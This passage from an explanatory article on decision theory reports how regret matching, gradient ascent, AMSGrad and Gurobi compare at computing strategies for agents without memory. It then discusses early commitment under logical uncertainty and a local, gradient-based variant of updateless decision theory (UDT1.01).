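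Most runs had a limit of four hours. The researchers started each of the seven methods from 12 random strategies and reported the median. These are the results for five of the eight algorithms across all 61 problems, where the last column counts ties:

| Algorithm | Finished | Found the best value of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Basic gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
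| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Individual problems show how much the results depend on the type of problem:

| Problem and approximate size | Gurobi | Basic gradient ascent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 | 10.38 in 4 min | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 4 s | 10.38 in 1 s |
| Simulation, 4 million | No strategy | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 21 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
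| Detection, 2.2 million | No strategy | 16.20, unfinished | 15.87 in 23 min | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65 in 39 s | 0.65 in 6 min |
| Random, 23 million | No strategy | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.97 in 13 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms basic gradient ascent, often by orders of magnitude. Regret matching also needs no tuning, whereas the AMSGrad results use the fastest of 27 settings for each problem. With that tuning, AMSGrad finished more often than any other algorithm, but no method was best on every problem.

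The faster methods often found good strategies. On the simulation problems that Gurobi finished, their strategies were as good as Gurobi's. The results on the random problems are less encouraging. On one with about 12,000 points, Gurobi took nearly two hours to find a strategy worth 1.00, while the other methods stopped within seconds at values between 0.90 and 0.97. The true optimum is unknown for the largest problems, so the "best value" there is only the best that any of the eight algorithms found.

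The researchers also constructed problems on which the fast methods fail. In one, an agent without memory must go left twice and then right twice to win 16, so its expected utility is $16x^2(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the probability of going left. The best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which is worth 1. Regret matching's first step is so large that it lands on always going left or always going right. Both strategies are worth nothing, but it stays there because both are KKT points. Gradient ascent reaches the best strategy if it starts close enough. In another problem, regret matching does better than gradient ascent. In a third, all the methods reach a poor strategy from almost every starting point.

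### Fixing a strategy before thinking

All these algorithms start with a complete description of the problem. An agent that wants to commit early may not have one. Working it out takes time, and an agent that waits risks learning something that changes which strategy it wants to follow.

Suppose an agent can take one of two boxes, one of which contains $60. An hour's calculation will reveal both which box has the money and a digit of pi. The agent currently thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the agent for the same stakes as before, but uses the digit instead of a coin, with odd standing for tails.

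| When the agent decides | Omega's game | Boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It settles everything before calculating | $45 | $30 | $75 |
| It settles everything after calculating | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| It commits to pay Omega, then calculates and chooses a box | $45 | $60 | $105 |

The third approach is best, but the agent has to know in advance which of its decisions should depend on the calculation. That is easy to see in this case, but if ten yes-or-no results might matter, there are 1,024 combinations of results and $2^{1024}$ ways to assign one of two actions to each combination. An agent with little time can't compare them all, and it may not know which calculations it will later think of doing.

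A series of LessWrong posts on a variant called UDT1.01 explores local alternatives to this search. The agent starts from a strategy and considers small changes to what it does after particular histories, counting their effects on predictors and copies as well as their direct results. If the effects of small changes add up, it can assess each change separately. In the five-step problem with two actions, it would need one slope for each of the 31 histories instead of a value for each of 2.1 billion strategies.

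This works only if expected utility changes smoothly with the strategy. The agent has no slope to follow when it faces the predictor that rewards a single deterministic strategy, or the one that poisons the wine if there is any chance the agent will drink it. Even when there is a slope, following it may lead to a poor local optimum, as it does for the agent that starts by tossing coins in the red and blue rooms.

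An agent that improves its strategy gradually can start with a rough plan and correct it as it learns more, which makes an early decision less risky. But it must decide which discoveries may change the weights it gives to different possibilities. If it changes those weights when it learns that the digit is odd and then recalculates its slopes, it will drop its commitment to pay Omega, which defeats the purpose of committing early.
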